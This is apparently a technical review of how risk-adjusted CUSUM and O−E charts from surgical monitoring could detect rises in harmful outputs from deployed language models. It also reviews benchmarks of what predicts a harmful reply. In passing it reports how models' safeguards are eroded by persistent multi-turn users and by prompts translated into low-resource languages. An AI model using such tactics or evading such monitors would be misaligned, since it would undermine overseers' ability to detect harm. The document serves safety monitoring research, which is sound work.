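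After another 86 operations, the comparison was back within even the narrower 5% limits. Each comparison used a 1% significance level, but the chance of at least one false alarm across thousands of overlapping comparisons is much higher, and nobody calculated it. An analysis of the same data by calendar year found no significant change, so the alarm may have been due to chance.

The 16 expected deaths matter because the power to detect a change depends on the number of expected events and hardly at all on the number of cases. At 3 harmful outputs per 100,000 replies, a company would have to grade about 530,000 replies to expect 16 harmful outputs.

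The method also has an advantage for a company whose risk model is still crude. Sismanidis, Bland and Poloniecki (2003), in *Properties of the cumulative risk-adjusted mortality (CRAM) chart*, explain that the method is meant for cases where the relative risks are known but the absolute risks are not. A prompt risk score that ranks requests well but gives no usable probability could fit that description. However, the method's moving baseline can hide a slow deterioration.

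### Deriving the likelihood-ratio weight

Steiner and colleagues replaced the O − E weights with weights that measure evidence for a specific change. At every case the chart compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the odds of harm are p/(1 − p), as predicted. Under the second, they are R times as large, where R is an odds ratio that the designer picks in advance, usually 2. Converting the second odds back to a probability gives

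q = Rp / (1 − p + Rp) = Rp / (1 + (R − 1)p).

The weight of an outcome is the natural logarithm of its probability under the second hypothesis divided by its probability under the first. A harmful output has probability q under one and p under the other, so its weight is ln(q/p) = ln R − ln(1 + (R − 1)p). For a safe reply, the probabilities are 1 − q and 1 − p. Since 1 − q = (1 − p)/(1 + (R − 1)p), the weight is −ln(1 + (R − 1)p). With y = 1 for a harmful output and y = 0 for a safe one, a single formula covers both:

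W = y·ln R − ln(1 + (R − 1)p).

The CUSUM X starts at zero and adds each weight in turn, never falling below zero: X(new) = max(0, X(old) + W). It raises an alarm when X reaches the control limit h. The weights are logarithms because the probabilities of independent outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add. When X is 4.5, the outcomes since it last left zero are e^4.5, or about 90, times as probable under the raised odds as under the predicted odds.

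| Expected harm p | CUSUM weight, harmful (R = 2) | CUSUM weight, safe (R = 2) | O − E weight, harmful | O − E weight, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | +0.69314 | −0.00001 | +0.99999 | −0.00001 |
| 0.04 | +0.654 | −0.039 | +0.96 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | +0.288 | −0.405 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The floor at zero stops good results from building up a negative total that would offset a later deterioration.

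A 1986 theorem shows that these weights detect a change to R fastest on average for a given rate of false alarms. Steiner and Woodall note that the proof applies only when every case has the same risk, and that with mixed risks the weights are only likely to be close to the best. The weights also assume that the odds rise by the same factor for every kind of case, but a new model version might instead become much worse on one kind of case.

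### What the heart-surgery data showed

In Steiner and colleagues' heart-surgery data, these weights removed the misleading signals about the trainees and the experienced surgeon. The risk model behind the weights was fitted to 2,218 operations with only 143 deaths. To check whether the result depended on chance in those data, Steiner and colleagues resampled the operations 1,000 times and refitted the model each time. The trainees' charts stayed within the limits even at the extremes. The experienced surgeon's chart briefly crossed the upper limit at the 95th percentile, so it is a little less certain that this surgeon's signal was misleading.

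The published risk model contains a misprint that anyone reusing it would need to correct. The paper gives the log-odds of death as −3.68 + 0.77 times the Parsonnet score, which would mean a 98% risk for a patient with a score of only 10. With 0.077 instead, the model reproduces both the 86% risk that the paper reports for the highest score, 71, and the paper's example weights. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, refitted the model to the same operations and obtained 0.0768.

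The paper's most useful result for choosing a chart is its comparison of likelihood-ratio weights with O − E weights. Steiner and colleagues put each kind of weight into a running sum with a floor at zero. They set both charts' limits to give an average run length (ARL) of 9,600 patients when nothing has changed, or about one false alarm every nine years. When the odds of death doubled, the chart with likelihood-ratio weights took an average of 215 patients to raise an alarm, and the chart with O − E weights took 485. At this hospital's death rate, about 14 deaths would be expected among 215 patients and 31 among 485.

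The delays differ because the two kinds of weights have different averages when nothing has changed. O − E weights average zero, so the sum drifts up and down by chance, and only a high limit keeps false alarms rare. Likelihood-ratio weights average slightly below zero, so the sum tends to fall back to its floor and a lower limit is enough. These delays were calculated from the hospital's own case mix for a hypothetical surgeon whose odds had doubled. Steiner and Woodall note that O − E weights do better only when the change is very small.

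### When every probability is tiny

For a small number x, ln(1 + x) is almost equal to x. If every p is small, the weights over a run of requests therefore add up to approximately

O·ln R − (R − 1)·E,

which for R = 2 is 0.693·O − E. At p = 0.04 the approximation overstates the amount subtracted by 2%, and at p = 0.5 by 23%. Software should use the exact formula, because a few requests may have a high p even when the average is minute. But the approximation describes how a chart of AI harm would behave.

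A chart for an AI model would behave differently from a surgical chart. In surgery, the death of a low-risk patient counts for much more than the death of a high-risk one. With Steiner and colleagues' limit of 4.5, a chart starting at zero would raise an alarm after seven deaths in a row among patients with a Parsonnet score of 0, but only after 18 among patients with a score of 50. With an AI model, a harmful reply scores 0.6931 if the request had p = 0.00001 and 0.6911 if it had p = 0.002, even though the second request was 200 times as risky. Almost all of the adjustment for risk comes from E, the total that the chart subtracts.

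A risk model that ranks requests well therefore gives the chart almost no benefit while the mix of requests stays the same. Giving every January request a p of 0.00003 would produce the same E of 30. The ranking matters in February, when the mix changes and a good risk model gives an E of 70, while the flat prediction would still give 30.

The approximation also turns the CUSUM into a rule that people can check by hand. Because of the floor at zero, X equals the largest sum of weights over any run of requests that ends now, or zero if every such sum is negative. With R = 2 and h = 4.5, dividing by 0.693 shows that the alarm sounds when, over some recent stretch,

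O ≥ 1.44·E + 6.5.

The chart raises an alarm at 21 observed harms in a stretch where 10 were expected, and at seven where almost none were expected. The second case is a weakness because one persistent user who finds a working trick could produce seven harmful outputs in an hour. The weights add up correctly only if outcomes are independent given p. Counting at most one harmful output per user per day would reduce the problem, provided E is calculated the same way, by adding up each user's predicted chance of getting at least one that day.

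A change confined to one kind of request is harder to detect. Suppose one category of harm accounts for 3 of the 30 harms expected each month, and a new model version triples that category's harms. Total harms rise from 30 to 36, a ratio of 1.2. With the same R and h, a single chart for all harms would take about three months on average to raise an alarm, while a chart for that category alone would take about six weeks. Separate charts for important categories are worth having, but each adds false alarms.

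### Predictions that are too low or too high

The formula gives the chart a definite tolerance for wrong predictions. Suppose nothing has changed, but the true probabilities are c times the predicted ones. The average movement per unit of E is then c·ln R − (R − 1). This is negative, as it should be, as long as

c < (R − 1)/ln R.

For R = 2, the sum starts to climb once the true number of harms exceeds 1.44 times the prediction. If the risk model predicts 30 harms a month and the true figure has always been 44, the sum keeps climbing and raises repeated false alarms. The threshold is lower for charts designed to detect smaller changes, at 1.23 for R = 1.5 compared with 1.82 for R = 3. It is also lower for high-risk requests. At p = 0.5 and R = 2, the sum starts to climb once the true probability passes 0.585, only 1.17 times the prediction.

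A risk model can do a lot of damage well below the threshold. When p is very small, the average time to an alarm follows exactly from the rate of harmful outputs and the steady subtraction of E. For R = 2 and h = 4.5, the results are:

| True harms divided by predicted harms | Average E before an alarm | Time at E = 30 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 351 | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 93 | 3 months |
| 1.44 | 32 | 1 month |
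| 2.0 | 9.7 | 10 days |

If the risk model predicts one-sixth fewer harmful outputs than occur (a ratio of actual to predicted of 1.2), false alarms become almost four times as frequent. An error of this size is easy to make, since a harm rate estimated from a reference month with 30 harmful outputs has a standard error of about 18%. A ratio of 1.2 produces the same alarms whether the risk model was wrong from the start or the AI model has become worse, so an investigation has to consider both.

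Overprediction instead delays the detection of real increases in harm. If the risk model predicts twice the true number of harms, a real doubling only brings the ratio up to 1, and the chart takes an average of 351 expected harms to signal, the same as its normal average between false alarms. Steiner and colleagues guard against this with a second CUSUM designed to detect a halving of the odds. In the rare-event approximation, it moves steadily towards an alarm when O/E is below 0.72. It would therefore have detected the overprediction of the logistic EuroSCORE, whose O/E had fallen to 0.52 by 2010. When this second chart signals, the analyst should check the baseline before concluding that harm has fallen.

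### Setting the control limit

No simple formula gives the limit for a desired ARL when the cases have different risks. Steiner and colleagues used a Markov chain, a model in which the next position depends only on the current one. They divided the range from 0 to 4.5 into 270 steps by multiplying every weight by 60 and rounding. A patient with a predicted risk of 2.5% then moves the sum down 1 step by surviving and up 40 by dying. Such patients made up 22% of the trainees' cases, so for the trainees' chart the downward move has a probability of 0.22 × 0.975 and the upward move 0.22 × 0.025. Going through all the patient types in this way gives the probability q(i, j) of moving from any step i to any step j. The average number of cases left before an alarm, L(i), then satisfies

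L(i) = 1 + the sum over j of q(i, j)·L(j),

where j runs over all the steps below the limit. A computer solves these equations together, and the value for step 0 is the ARL. The designer tries different limits until the ARL is long enough.

The rounding would fail for AI traffic because a weight of −0.00001 multiplied by 60 rounds to zero, so the sum would never come down. Registering a weight that small would require dividing the chart's range into 450,000 steps. A practical alternative is to treat a batch of requests whose p adds up to 0.01 as one case, which needs only about 450 steps. The designer can also use simulation, drawing requests from the reference deployment, making each one harmful with probability p, running the chart until it alarms, and averaging the run lengths over thousands of repetitions. Wittenberg warns that simulation becomes slow when the ARL is long.

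Steiner, Cook and Farewell (2001), in *Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Binary Surgical Outcomes*, describe the choice of limit as a trade-off between excess deaths before an alarm and investigations of innocent doctors. A higher limit reduces these investigations but allows more deaths. They also warn against dismissing an alarm because the chart had been quiet for a long time. An alarm after 500 uneventful patients may reflect a change that began with the last 50.

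Even with correct predictions, the ARL depends on the case mix. Risk adjustment makes the average weight right for each request, but riskier requests provide more evidence, so each one moves the sum further. When harms are rare, a chart with R = 2 and h = 4.5 gives a false alarm every 351 expected harms on average, whatever the requests are. That is about one false alarm a year at January's 30 expected harms a month, but one every five months at February's 70, even though the model is unchanged.

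A limit copied from surgery would also give the wrong average run length (ARL). In heart surgery, a limit of 4.5 gives an average of 9,600 patients, or about 620 expected deaths, before a false alarm. When harms are rare, the same limit gives false alarms nearly twice as often per expected event.

Wittenberg examined more than 100,000 surgical case mixes and found that a changing mix could almost double the number of false alarms. According to the article's abstract, false alarms decrease as average risk rises. That is hard to reconcile with the weights, which imply more false alarms per patient as risk rises from low levels. Steiner, Cook and Farewell recommend changing the limit whenever the mix shifts dramatically.

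*Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* (2015) describes a way to set the control limit automatically. For each new patient, a simulation based on the actual sequence of risks finds the limit that keeps the chance of a false alarm constant, given that none has occurred before. The ARL then stays near its target for any case mix, and the designer doesn't have to predict the mix. If many risky requests arrived, such a limit would rise to keep the number of false alarms per million requests steady. The drawback is that the chart would need more evidence to detect a real deterioration while the limit is high. A company could instead keep the limit h fixed and state the ARL in expected harms, as long as its reviewers can handle more alarms in risky months.

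Errors in the risk model still distort the false-alarm rate when limits adapt, but in simulations from the same work they distorted it less than with a fixed limit. The size of the reference sample and the overall event rate were among the strongest influences on this distortion. Both matter for AI, because even a very large sample may contain few harmful outputs.

*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) adjusts the limit to account for the error. The method resamples the reference data, refits the risk model to each resample, and calculates how much the required limit varies. It then raises the limit enough to give, for example, 90% confidence that the chance of a false alarm within a set period is at most 10%. With only 30 harmful outputs in the reference data, the increase would probably be large and make detection much slower.

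### Which chart to use

Surgeons and statisticians have argued over this choice in print. In *Debate*, the Edinburgh surgeons O'Neill, Wigmore and Harrison (2015) recommended the O − E chart because it is simple to build and, for readers who know its caveats, easy to interpret. Steiner and Woodall replied the following year under the same heading. They ran a CUSUM 10,000 times on each of the surgeons' four simulated scenarios.

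When nothing had changed, each chart was above its limit in about 3% of runs at patient 200. When mortality was 2% from the start instead of the expected 1%, the O − E chart was above its limit more often at patient 50 (8% of runs, against 5% for the CUSUM), but the CUSUM did so more often at patient 200 (32% against 21%). The gap was widest when patients 94 to 99 all died. At patient 100, the CUSUM was then above its limit in every run, compared with 32% of runs for the O − E chart.

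All patients in a scenario had the same expected risk, so the simulations tested the accumulation rule and not the risk adjustment. Both charts usually missed a small rise in mortality when there were few events. When mortality rose from 10% to 12.5% after patient 100, only 12% of the CUSUMs and 7% of the O − E charts were above their limits a hundred patients later. Setting R near 1.3, to match the size of the change, raised the CUSUM figure to only 15%.

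People on both sides of the argument have favored combining the O − E chart with a CUSUM. Steiner and Woodall recommend showing surgeons the O − E chart and running a CUSUM in the background to decide when to signal. One of the O − E chart's inventors had already added a CUSUM-based signal to it in 2005.

*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) combines an O − E line and a CUSUM in one chart, but displays only the line. When the CUSUM raises an alarm, the chart colours the line from the last point where the CUSUM was zero up to the alarm, red for deterioration and green for improvement. The change in O − E over the coloured section gives the number of potentially avoidable or avoided events.

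Cordier and colleagues tried the combined chart on 45 surgeons in Lyon, using a broad outcome that affected 19% of operations. Over 145 operations, one digestive surgeon had only 2.5 fewer adverse events than expected, but the chart marked two bad stretches, with two and three excess events, and three good ones. Two of the good stretches began around the surgeon's return from a holiday.

The holiday pattern could easily be chance, since it rests on one surgeon and someone noticed it afterwards. The chart also overstates the counts of avoidable events, because it selects each stretch for having an unusual number of events. Cordier and colleagues acknowledge that the chart also hides the CUSUM, so users can't see how close it is to an alarm.

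The merged design is attractive for a company because managers can understand "12 more harmful outputs than expected" without training, and the alarm keeps a known false-alarm rate. Engineers can plot the CUSUM separately to see how close the next alarm is.

### Proposals for language models

Sequential alarms have been proposed for language models, but mostly without risk adjustment. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that statisticians should treat a deployed model as a process that changes over time and monitor it with the methods of industrial quality control. Each completed interaction yields a score, such as a safety rating or a calibration error. An alarm goes off when a statistic built from these scores passes a limit chosen to control false alarms. The paper proposes a research programme and includes no data or worked example.

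Xie's framework leaves open what the score should be. Under it, changes in the prompts, the user population, the model and the refusal policy are all reasons for an alarm, and a raw harm score would respond to all of them. Using W as the score would remove the effect of riskier prompts, to the extent that p is accurate. Xie's main technical warning also applies to W. Users adapt to earlier replies, so the scores depend on one another, and a limit calculated for independent cases may give the wrong false-alarm rate.

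Three other papers from 2026 apply the CUSUM to narrower problems. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* concerns software that chooses among companies offering the same openly available models. It monitors each approved provider's accuracy with a likelihood-ratio CUSUM and a limit of ln(100), or 4.6. The expected accuracy is a single figure recorded at approval, so a run of harder questions could make it look as if the provider had got worse. The paper also shows that the detection delay is inversely proportional to the square of the drop in accuracy, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

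*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which cites Xie, tries to detect the point within a single reply at which the model starts making things up. When a CUSUM with learned weights caught the onset, it raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens (word fragments), compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens. This supports accumulating evidence with well-chosen weights in general, but the method has no counterpart to case mix.

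*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports much worse results. Its monitoring rules were developed on GPT-4o-mini and then applied unchanged to two other models, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The CUSUM caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule on a different measure caught 11 and 16 of the 18, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations meant to be stable.

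The failure was partly due to the design, because the CUSUM could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and the first planned change came at turn 34. The baseline was a more fundamental problem. Quality fell from the first turn even in the conversations meant to define normal behaviour, so in most set-ups no limit on the main measure could keep false alarms down to 5%. A company should therefore check that O stays close to E throughout the reference period, both early and late in conversations, before it sets a limit.

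## Benchmark tests of what predicts a harmful reply

To use the charts, a company must first calculate p, which requires features of a request that predict whether the reply will be harmful. The main candidates are the topic, the language, the length of the conversation, the user's history and a prompt risk score. Researchers have tested most of these by giving models prompts chosen to provoke harm. Such tests can show roughly how much a feature multiplies the odds of a harmful reply, but they can't be used to estimate p itself, because harmful replies are far more common in the tests than in ordinary traffic.

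### Topic and product

Models refuse some kinds of harmful request almost every time and others rarely. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts covering 335 kinds of risk. An AI grader scored each reply 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for partial compliance and 0 for full compliance. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.00 on fraud and on self-harm, but 0.42 on advice in heavily regulated industries and 0.21 on automated decision-making.

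The ranking of topics by score differs between models. On disinformation, Grok 4.3 scored 0.94 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.00, but on hate speech Gemini did better (0.77 against 0.62). A company therefore has to estimate the effect of each topic from its own deployment. The test used only eight prompts for each kind of risk, two in each of four languages, so the scores for narrow topics are rough.

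GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on every topic because filters blocked all the prompts before they reached the models. Filters are part of the reference deployment, so p for these prompts would be close to zero regardless of how the models would have answered. If a filter later failed, O would rise above E even though the model had not changed.

Human ratings also show that the chance of a harmful reply varies widely by topic. Hu and colleagues looked at prompts that people had rated as harmful in a given category and counted how often the reply was harmful in the same category. This happened for 24.9% of sexual prompts, 11.3% of self-harm prompts, 8.3% of violent prompts and 7.3% of hateful prompts. In a second test with 600 public prompts and six models, the rates for sexual content (27.1%) and hate (7.3%) were close to those in the first test, but violence rose to 20.6% and self-harm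 fell to 2.3%. An AI grader labelled the second set and counted some accurate historical answers as violent. The measured effect of topic therefore depends on the grader and on the prompts chosen to represent each topic.

Topic also matters because risky requests in real traffic are concentrated in a few areas. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, sexual content made up 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as toxic. A change in the number of sexual requests could therefore affect the overall harm rate more than a change in any other topic.

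The product through which a request arrives may also help predict a harmful reply. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its chat website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The same request may therefore have a different p in Anthropic's own app than through the interface for outside developers, which lacks those instructions.

### Language

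Early tests found large differences between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that in 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data, and the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in such languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content as prompts in widely used languages, even when users were not trying to defeat the safeguards.

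More recent gaps are smaller. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B with the same 75 prompts in six languages. None of the English replies were unsafe, while 35 of the 375 replies in the other five languages were (9.3%). The prompts were machine-translated and a small guard model labelled the replies, so some of the 35 may be errors. A risk model fitted to these numbers alone would give the other languages infinitely higher odds of an unsafe reply than English, because English had none.

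Human graders give stronger evidence. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes tested two openly available models in ten languages, from French to Telugu. The share of acceptable replies in every language was within about 10–15% of the English figure. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged behind English, so the amount of training data does not fully explain the gap. The gap varied with the type of harm, which is a reason to let the effect of language differ by topic. Each result comes from a single run, and most languages had only a few annotators.

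In *AIR-BENCH Live*, the 12 models without the blocking filters scored about 0.04 lower on average in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to about 0.49, but two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher outside English. For models that read images as well as text, *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) reports only slightly more unsafe replies in low-resource languages.

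The risk model should therefore include language, but the effect of language should be estimated for each deployment, because a fixed penalty for every language other than English would be wrong for some models.

Graders' accuracy also varies by language. The guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) missed 22.2% of harmful replies in Hindi and 4.6% in English. If the true harm rates in the two languages were equal, these misses alone would make the measured rate in Hindi 18% lower. The Hindi term in the risk model would then reflect the grader's errors as well as the deployment's harm rate. The chart would still work as long as the same grader labels the reference replies and the later ones, but the lower measured rate would not show that the model is safer in Hindi.

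### Conversation length

Models that at first refuse a harmful request often comply when the user persists. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three openly available models with one prompt seeking specialised medical advice and another about building weapons. A second copy of each model simulated a user who kept pursuing the same goal, and a guard model labelled every reply.

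| Model and prompt | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

For GPT-OSS-20B with the medical prompt, the odds of an unsafe reply were about 11 times as high by the sixth reply as at the first. Over the next 45 replies, the odds rose another 2.2-fold. Because most of the increase comes early, the logarithm of the turn number suits a risk model better than the turn number itself.

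The experiment can't separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of persistence, because the simulated user never dropped the harmful goal. A sixth question about algebra homework probably carries little more risk than the first, so the effect of length should depend on how risky the user's messages look.

A similar fall occurs earlier in medical conversations. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of Japanese medical conversations, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. The average score fell by 0.75 standard deviations between the first and second turns and by 0.24 between the second and third.

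Predicting a harmful reply from the latest message alone can be misleading. In Salmani and Lewis's longer conversations, the guard model rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe over time, while the replies kept getting worse. The simulated user may have pursued the harmful goal in some of these messages with indirect wording that the guard model missed. A risk model could allow for this by using the highest prompt risk score of the user's messages so far.

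*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) reports that users of companion chatbots wrote most of the first harmful messages, and that the chatbots matched or exceeded the users' rates only in later turns. Users' messages therefore often contain a warning before the chatbot's first harmful reply, which supports looking at them when predicting such replies.

### User history

A small group of users can account for much of the harm. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public requests for images from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, in February and March 2026. Grok produced an image in 50,041 conversations, and they confirmed that in 1,526 of these (3.05%) it made a sexualised image of a person at a user's request. All 1,526 cases came from about 4% of the people who requested images.

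| Users with a confirmed case | Number of users | Share of the 1,526 cases | Average cases per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine most active | 9 | 20.3% | 34 |
| Other repeat requesters | 161 | 35.9% | 3.4 |
| One case only | 669 | 43.8% | 1 |

The true concentration is probably higher, because the researchers sampled only some conversations. Someone with several harmful images on X might appear in the data once or not at all.

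Fontana and colleagues did not test whether a user's history improves the prediction, and concentration alone does not show that it does. The nine most active users may simply have made more harmful requests, each with the same chance of success as anyone else's. The text of the request would then account for the risk, and the user's history would add nothing. History would help if these users had also learned wording that works, or if their requests looked harmless unless one knew what they had asked before.

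No public study appears to have measured how much a user's history improves the prediction of a harmful reply once the request is known. The large public chat logs are poorly suited to such a study. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) notes that WildChat identifies users only by a hashed IP address, which is far less reliable than an account login. AI companies have the login data and could run the test.

### The prompt risk score

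A prompt risk score seems the most direct predictor of a harmful reply, but it can be a weak one. The severity ratings that Hu and colleagues collected for 1,250 prompts and their replies give these results:

| Human rating of the prompt | Prompts | Reply less severe | Equally severe | More severe | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 396 | 0 | 364 | 32 | 32 (8.1%) |
| Harmful | 854 | 763 | 83 | 8 | 109 (12.8%) |
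| All | 1,250 | 763 (61%) | 447 (36%) | 40 (3%) | 141 (11.3%) |

Most of the 36% with equal severity were safe prompts with safe replies. The odds of a harmful reply were only 1.7 times as high for harmful prompts as for safe ones. Because the annotators wrote the prompts for a safety test, even the safe ones often touched on sensitive subjects. One safe prompt stated only that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and the reply explained how it crushed fingers. A prompt score would probably separate safe from harmful replies better in ordinary traffic, where most requests are about harmless subjects.

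The score also predicts severe harm better than mild harm. Of the 32 harmful replies to safe prompts, 29 were low severity and three were medium severity. All seven high-severity replies followed prompts that people had rated harmful.

If a company used the harmful label as p, giving the 854 harmful prompts a value of 1 and the others 0, E would be 854 and O would be 141. The number of harmful replies could then increase sixfold before O reached E. The company has to convert the score into the probability of a harmful reply. To do this, it groups or smooths the requests by score, grades their replies in the reference deployment, and uses the observed frequency of harm at each score as p. In this collection, p would be 12.8% for prompts labeled "harmful" and 8.1% for those labeled "safe".

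The mapping from a prompt's score to p, the chance of a harmful reply, is specific to each deployment. In Hu and colleagues' second test, Grok 4 replied harmfully to 27.0% of harmful prompts and 14.0% of safe ones, while gpt-oss-120b replied harmfully to 7.4% and 8.6%. A score that marks a prompt as harmful would therefore raise p for Grok 4 and slightly lower it for gpt-oss-120b.

The mapping also depends on the classifier, so a company that changes the classifier behind its prompt score has to fit the mapping again. In real conversations from five chatbot platforms, *ShareChat* (2025) reports toxic user messages in 6.8% or 9.7% of conversations and toxic replies in 3.0% or 5.8%, depending on which of two classifiers labelled them.

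### Trained predictors of reply harm

Some guard models produce a score that looks like a probability. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the scores of nine guard models match their actual accuracy on 12 sets of prompts and replies. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across bands of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

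The best guard models had average errors of 14.4 percentage points for prompts and 11.4 for replies. Most were overconfident, with many predictions above 90%. Even a model that classified well could be poorly calibrated. On prompts that used tricks to get past safeguards, the guard model WildGuard scored 92.8% on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, but its calibration error was 34.9 points.

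Calibration also changed with the model that wrote the replies. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 10.5 points on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4 points on replies from another model, Solar. If a company replaces its AI model but keeps its grader, the grader's error rate may therefore change, which could look like a change in harm on the chart.

Two systems from 2026 predict the harm of a reply before the model has finished writing it.

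#### ForeSight

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, to predict whether the finished reply will be harmful. The system reads these numbers just after the model produces its first token. It keeps those that best separate harmful from harmless replies in the training data, groups the ones that rise and fall together, and averages each group. On one benchmark, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648. A small neural network then turns the averages into a probability of harm. To label the training data, three AI graders read the complete replies, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

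ForeSight's F1 scores on five benchmarks ranged from 64% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 83% for Qwen3-8B. It beat almost every competing method, including guard models that saw the prompt and the first ten tokens of the reply. However, the F1 scores do not all seem to be calculated the same way. ForeSight's seem to be averages over the harmful and harmless classes, while those of Latent Guard, a main competitor, seem to cover harmful replies alone, which usually gives a lower score when harm is rare. This difference probably explains part of ForeSight's lead over Latent Guard on Qwen3-8B.

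The best score, 83% for Qwen3-8B, also depends on very few harmful replies. That score and the accuracy of 98.94% are consistent with a test set of 94 replies, one of them harmful, where ForeSight caught the harmful reply and raised one false alarm. On another benchmark, the figures are consistent with a test set of 103 replies, three of them harmful, where ForeSight caught one of the three.

The system predicts less well on new kinds of prompt. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, the average F1 fell to between 42% and 59% for Llama and between 59% and 72% for Qwen. The unanimity rule removed the ambiguous replies, which are the hardest to predict. F1 and accuracy measure decisions at a fixed threshold, so they don't measure whether 2% of replies are harmful when the predicted risk is 2%.

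#### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses calibration directly. For each prompt, a model begins a reply, then randomly samples 16 endings from the same point. A judge model labels the endings, and ProbGuard is trained to predict the share labelled unsafe. Its input is the prompt and the replying model's probabilities for its 50 most likely tokens at each of the first few steps. These probabilities contain more information than the chosen tokens alone, because they also show which other tokens the model nearly chose.

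Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on three models and three sets of prompts, using the first ten tokens. Its calibration error ranged from 0.7 to 9.9 percentage points. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and target, was 0.014 for Qwen3-8B on one set of prompts, compared with 0.115 for the best competing method. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and prompt set, ProbGuard reduced the Brier score by about 80%. The comparison favours ProbGuard somewhat, because it was trained on this kind of target and most of the guard models were not.

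These results are good for prompts with a substantial chance of harm, but they do not extend to the lower risks in ordinary traffic. With 16 samples per prompt, a target can only be a multiple of 1/16 (6.25%). A request with a true risk of one in 10,000 gets a target of 0 in 99.84% of cases. In the rest it gets 6.25%, which is 625 times too high. These errors cancel on average over enough requests, but 3,000 training prompts with 16 samples each give only 48,000 replies, of which about five would be harmful at that risk.

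Taking more samples reduces the error slowly. Compared with estimates from 128 samples, the typical error was 7.1 percentage points with 16 samples and 4.6 with 32. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes the same difficulty with toxic replies. Its experiments used 100 samples per prompt instead of 10 because most prompts were so unlikely to produce a toxic reply, and even then most prompts produced none. Measuring a risk of one in 10,000 takes thousands of sampled replies to a single request.

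The judge model is a further limitation, because it wrongly labelled 5.8% of safe replies as unsafe on one test set. At that rate, a request that never receives a harmful reply would have an average target of 5.8%, about 2,000 times the chatbot's average harm rate of 3 per 100,000. ProbGuard would be well calibrated to these targets, but its E would be far too high.

### Which features a baseline may use

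A baseline feature must not depend on the monitored model's behaviour, just as a surgical risk score must not include the patient's time on the heart-lung machine. ForeSight and ProbGuard break this rule when they use data from the monitored model, even if their predictions are accurate.

Suppose a detector reads the first tokens of each reply and gives the reply a high or low warning. In this invented example, 20% of the reference deployment's replies with a high warning are harmful, compared with 0.01% of those with a low warning. A new version of the model then receives the same 100,000 requests, but its first tokens lead to a high warning four times as often.

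| | Reference | New version |
|---|---|---|
| High warnings | 100 | 400 |
| Harmful outputs (O) | 30 | 90 |
| E from a risk model that uses the warning | 30 | 90 |
| O/E with the warning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| E from a risk model that uses only the request | 30 | 30 |
| O/E with only the request | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The probability of harm after a high warning is still 20%, so the observed harm matches the predictions of the risk model that uses the warning. The warning is a mediator, a step through which the change in the AI model leads to more harm. Adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it.

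Wang and colleagues provide some experimental evidence that hidden states work this way. When they kept the first token fixed and shifted the hidden state away from the direction that ForeSight associates with harm, the share of harmful replies fell from 79% to 70%. A shift in a random direction lowered it to 74%, so only about half of the fall was specific to the harmful direction.

Past flagged replies cause the same problem more slowly. If a worse model gives harmful replies to twice as many users, twice as many users will have a record of flagged replies. A risk model that treats this record as a sign of a dangerous user then raises E for all their later requests. A history of what users asked avoids the most direct form of the problem, but it still depends partly on the model, because people return to a chatbot that gives them what they want.

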